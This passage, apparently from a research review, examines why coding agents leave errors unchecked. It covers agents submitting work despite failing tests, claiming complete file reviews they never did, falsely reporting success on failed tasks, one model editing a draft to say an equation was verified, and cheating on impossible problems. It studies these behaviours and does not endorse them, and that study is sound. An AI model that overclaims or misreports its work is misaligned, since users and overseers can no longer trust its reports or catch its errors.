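A passing test run was a weak predictor of whether the agent's work was right. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests for their request 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. Of the failed submissions, 59% followed a passing run, and these figures imply that about 61% of the successful ones did too. Used as a grader, the agent's own test run would have a Youden's index J of only about 0.02.

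Testing may still have been useful, because earlier runs could have caught errors that the agent then fixed. In a separate sample of 600 submissions, agents had seen a test fail before 77% of the unsuccessful submissions and 62% of the successful ones. The low J means only that a pass at the end is weak evidence about whether errors remain.

Cuadron and Gupta write that agents "test what they wrote, not what was asked". Agents also broke behavior they had added earlier and could no longer remember adding. In 38.5% of first failures, the new request's tests all passed and only earlier behavior broke. A grader that tested only the new request would have rewarded those submissions. However, a model that re-ran disputed cases attributed 795 of 4,787 failures to hidden tests in the benchmark that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it.

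Agents sometimes submitted work even though their own tests had failed. In at least 43 of 300 unsuccessful submissions, a test that failed in grading had also failed the last time it appeared in the agent's own test output. More checking would not have helped in these cases, because the agent had already found the problem.

*FeatureArc* (2026), another benchmark whose features build on earlier ones, found that agents usually dismissed a failing final test without checking whether it had failed before their change. Greenblatt's correspondent complained about the same behavior. After failing a stage, agents did not notice the error in 94.9% of the stages that followed. Claude Opus 5.5 used about 15% of its tool calls for testing regardless of whether it had passed the previous stage, so hidden errors did not prompt it to test more. Even tests aimed at every listed criterion could miss behavior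 that the task specified.

How often agents test their work varies a lot between models. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) recorded whether agents ran a demonstration script for the program they had built. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran it in every trial, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 80%, GPT-5 in 53%, and Gemini Flash in none. The paper reports that these rates fall as capability falls, but it sorted the models by the rates themselves, so the ordering doesn't show that capability was the cause. The models also came from different developers and may have been trained with different graders.

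### Claims of work that agents did not do

An agent can also claim to have finished work it never did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review collections of files, such as the code for a payments service or a set of mathematical proofs. They counted a file as touched if any line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched.

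The researchers then had a language model compare each report with the record of which files the agent had touched. The table gives the results for five models and for all twelve. The last three columns divide up the incomplete reviews.

| Model | Reviews that left a file untouched | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
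| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| All twelve | 68% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers planted, while runs that touched every file missed 32.4%.

Leaving a file unread is a failure to do the work rather than a failure to check it. But an agent could have checked its claim of a complete review by comparing the list of files with the commands it had run. The rates apply only to demanding reviews, because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behavior.

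*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines only failed attempts. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, agents that gave an explicit completion signal reported success in 75.8% of their failures. On the tau2-bench benchmark, agents falsely reported success in 44–52% of failures when only the agent could act, but in 3% when an independent process could verify its actions. This difference is consistent with agents reporting more accurately when false reports can be detected, though the tasks came from different domains.

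The same study found that when agents failed, they falsely reported success more often on easier tasks. Although this seems to contradict Greenblatt, both findings could hold, because agents may fail easy tasks so rarely that a user seldom sees a false report, even if most failures produce one.

False reports can be rare on small tasks. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave agents small repositories in which a shortcut looked like a finished job. Fourteen combinations of a model and agent software each made 12 attempts at these tasks. Most never claimed to have finished the job after taking the shortcut, while Codex and Gemini CLI, the OpenAI and Google products, each did so twice.

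Developers now measure some of this behavior themselves and publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false claims of completion, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors found in coding. In one incident described in OpenAI's card, GPT-5.6 Sol edited an internal research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified.

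OpenAI looked for such incidents by simulating how the model would act on real coding tasks from its employees. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the most frequent kind of misbehavior occurred in about 0.25% of these tasks. In the file reviews, the three GPT-5.6 models gave a misleading report in 93.6% of the cases where they left a file untouched. The two figures are compatible because OpenAI's is a share of all tasks, many of which the model presumably completed, while the other is a share of only the incomplete reviews, which researchers had designed to be laborious.

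A model can also look better in its system card than it does to users. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, says that the model matched or exceeded Opus 4.6 on all six scores for behavior in agentic coding. Greenblatt doubts that such scores predict how the model would behave in his own work, because Anthropic's cards also described Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favorably. He suggests that the problems appear on tasks near the limit of a model's ability, and that a fixed set of test tasks becomes easier for each new model.

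### Whether agents can learn to check

The best evidence that training can improve an agent's checking comes from *ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model to alternate between writing code and verifying it. The model writes its own tests, runs them with a tool, and uses the results to revise the program. Training rewards verification as well as the final code, and assigns credit to individual turns rather than to the whole attempt.

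After training with only three turns per problem, the model kept improving its programs for more than 20 turns on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. This carryover to much longer attempts is encouraging for agentic work. The model also became significantly more likely to solve a problem at least once in several attempts, so the training seems to have expanded what it could solve.

However, Jin and colleagues present their method as a remedy for training on outcomes alone, which they say leaves self-verification unreliable. *ReVeal* is therefore evidence that rewarding checks works, as RISE is in mathematics, but not that exact grading of the result would have been enough. Its problems also involve self-contained programs, which are easier to write tests for than a vague user request.

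Among runs in which only the result was graded, the one by Du and colleagues comes closest to tracking checks over training. They recorded how often agents reread the files they had changed, and found that rereading became more common. But they did not compare the run with one that used a less accurate grader, and rereading a file is a much weaker check than running the program as a user would.

OpenAI's experience with o3, a reasoning model from 2025, is evidence about how models report their work rather than whether they check it. Smyth and colleagues recount that OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI says it reduced these claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. This is the developer's own diagnosis, so it deserves more weight than an outsider's guess. But the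 GPT-5.6 models, released after that intervention, still gave misleading reports about most of their incomplete reviews. Learning to admit that a task is impossible evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will admit to leaving a possible task unfinished.

It is less clear whether checking learned on mathematics carries over to agents. To check its work, an agent may need to start a server, open a page and click a button, and a habit of re-deriving equations doesn't obviously include those steps. Another reason for doubt is that in the SRPO experiment, visible reasoning did not spread from mathematics to most programming problems, even within one training run.

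Reasoning models don't seem to avoid false reports either. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Qwen3-Max-Thinking falsely reported success in 79% of its failures on tau2-bench, the highest rate of the models tested. In its reasoning, it often justified its claim that the task was complete instead of checking it. This is weak evidence against transfer, because the model's training mixed many kinds of data and there was no version trained without mathematics for comparison.

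For a direct test, researchers could train a copy of a base model on exactly graded mathematics alone, then give the original and the copy the same tools and agentic tasks. They could count the commands that might have exposed a failure and the errors each model repaired as a result. As in mathematics, another copy trained with random rewards would be a useful control.

### Other causes of unchecked work

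Poor grading is only one possible reason agents leave errors in their work. Each explanation in the table predicts a different result in some comparison that researchers could run.

| Possible cause | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grading | Train copies of one model with graders that differ only in accuracy | Copies with the weaker grader check less |
| Inability | Tell the agent that its work is wrong | It still can't find the error |
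| Context limits | Give the same task with more or less room left | Checks disappear as room runs out |
| Prompts and software | Change the instructions or tools but not the model | Checking changes with them |
| Imitation | Test the model before reinforcement learning | It already skips the same checks |
| Training tasks that were too easy | Compare reports with logs from training | Reports were accurate in training and became false only on harder tasks |

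There is strong evidence that agents are unable to check their work reliably. Cuadron and Gupta had each model review finished programs written by the various models, half of them right and half wrong. The reviewers were correct 53% of the time, and none had a J above 0.15. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes Mehta's analysis of 1,750 attempts at 50 tasks, in which one model submitted work every time but solved only 44%. Failures were often consistent across repeated runs, as one would expect if a model kept misreading the task in the same way.

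But inability can't explain every missed error. When Cuadron and Gupta told five models only that verification had failed, the models repaired between 29% and 45% of their failed submissions in one round. They could find and fix many of their errors, but mostly lacked a sign that a particular piece of work needed another look.

A second look at every submission might add little reward, even under an exact grader. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 10% of requests and repaired 30% of its failed submissions when told about them. When the researchers falsely told GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra that correct work had failed, about 2% of the extra rounds made it incorrect. Under the payoff model, these rates mean that a second look at every submission would raise GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by only about 1.2 points. Training would need roughly 9,000 attempts to distinguish that gain from chance by the two-standard-error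 rule used earlier. For GPT-6 Astra, the gain is about 2 points, and training would need about 2,800 attempts. These estimates are rough because the rates come from different runs, but they suggest that a model could fail to learn a useful second look even if the grader has no faults.

Context limits probably explain some of what Greenblatt saw. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it filled its context window. Opus 4.6 has a window five times as large and tended to stop later, though still well short of the limit. Context limits don't explain the incomplete file reviews, because every collection fit in every model's context window. They also don't easily explain the failures in *BOBA*, where each request began a new conversation. A model could still have learned in training to avoid long attempts, and it might keep doing so even when it has plenty of context left.

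Prompts and software can change how much work an agent does, but they haven't reliably made its reports accurate or helped it notice its errors. According to *Section 4a*, Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, but on 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate part of each review to other agents. More runs then covered every file, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading, depending on the model. Cuadron and Gupta tried three other kinds of agent software with four models, and none increased the number of sequences completed.

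Imitation is the hardest explanation to assess. People also declare work finished without testing it, so a model could learn the habit from its training text. Fu's success with better fine-tuning examples shows that imitation can change the behavior, but not that imitation caused the behavior in the first place. If a model already stopped after a few easy tests before reinforcement learning, the reward would at most have preserved the habit. Imitation would be a poor explanation if the habit grew during reinforcement learning, and grew faster with a weaker grader.

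The last explanation in the table comes from Smyth and colleagues. On easy training tasks, a model may always do the work it reports. An exact grader would then reward it every time, but the reward would never distinguish doing the work from only claiming to have done it. The difference would appear only later, on tasks long or tedious enough that the model stops early. This could produce unchecked work and false reports without a single grading error in training. To distinguish this explanation from weak grading, someone would have to compare agents' reports during training with their logs and rewards to see whether false reports were already earning rewards.
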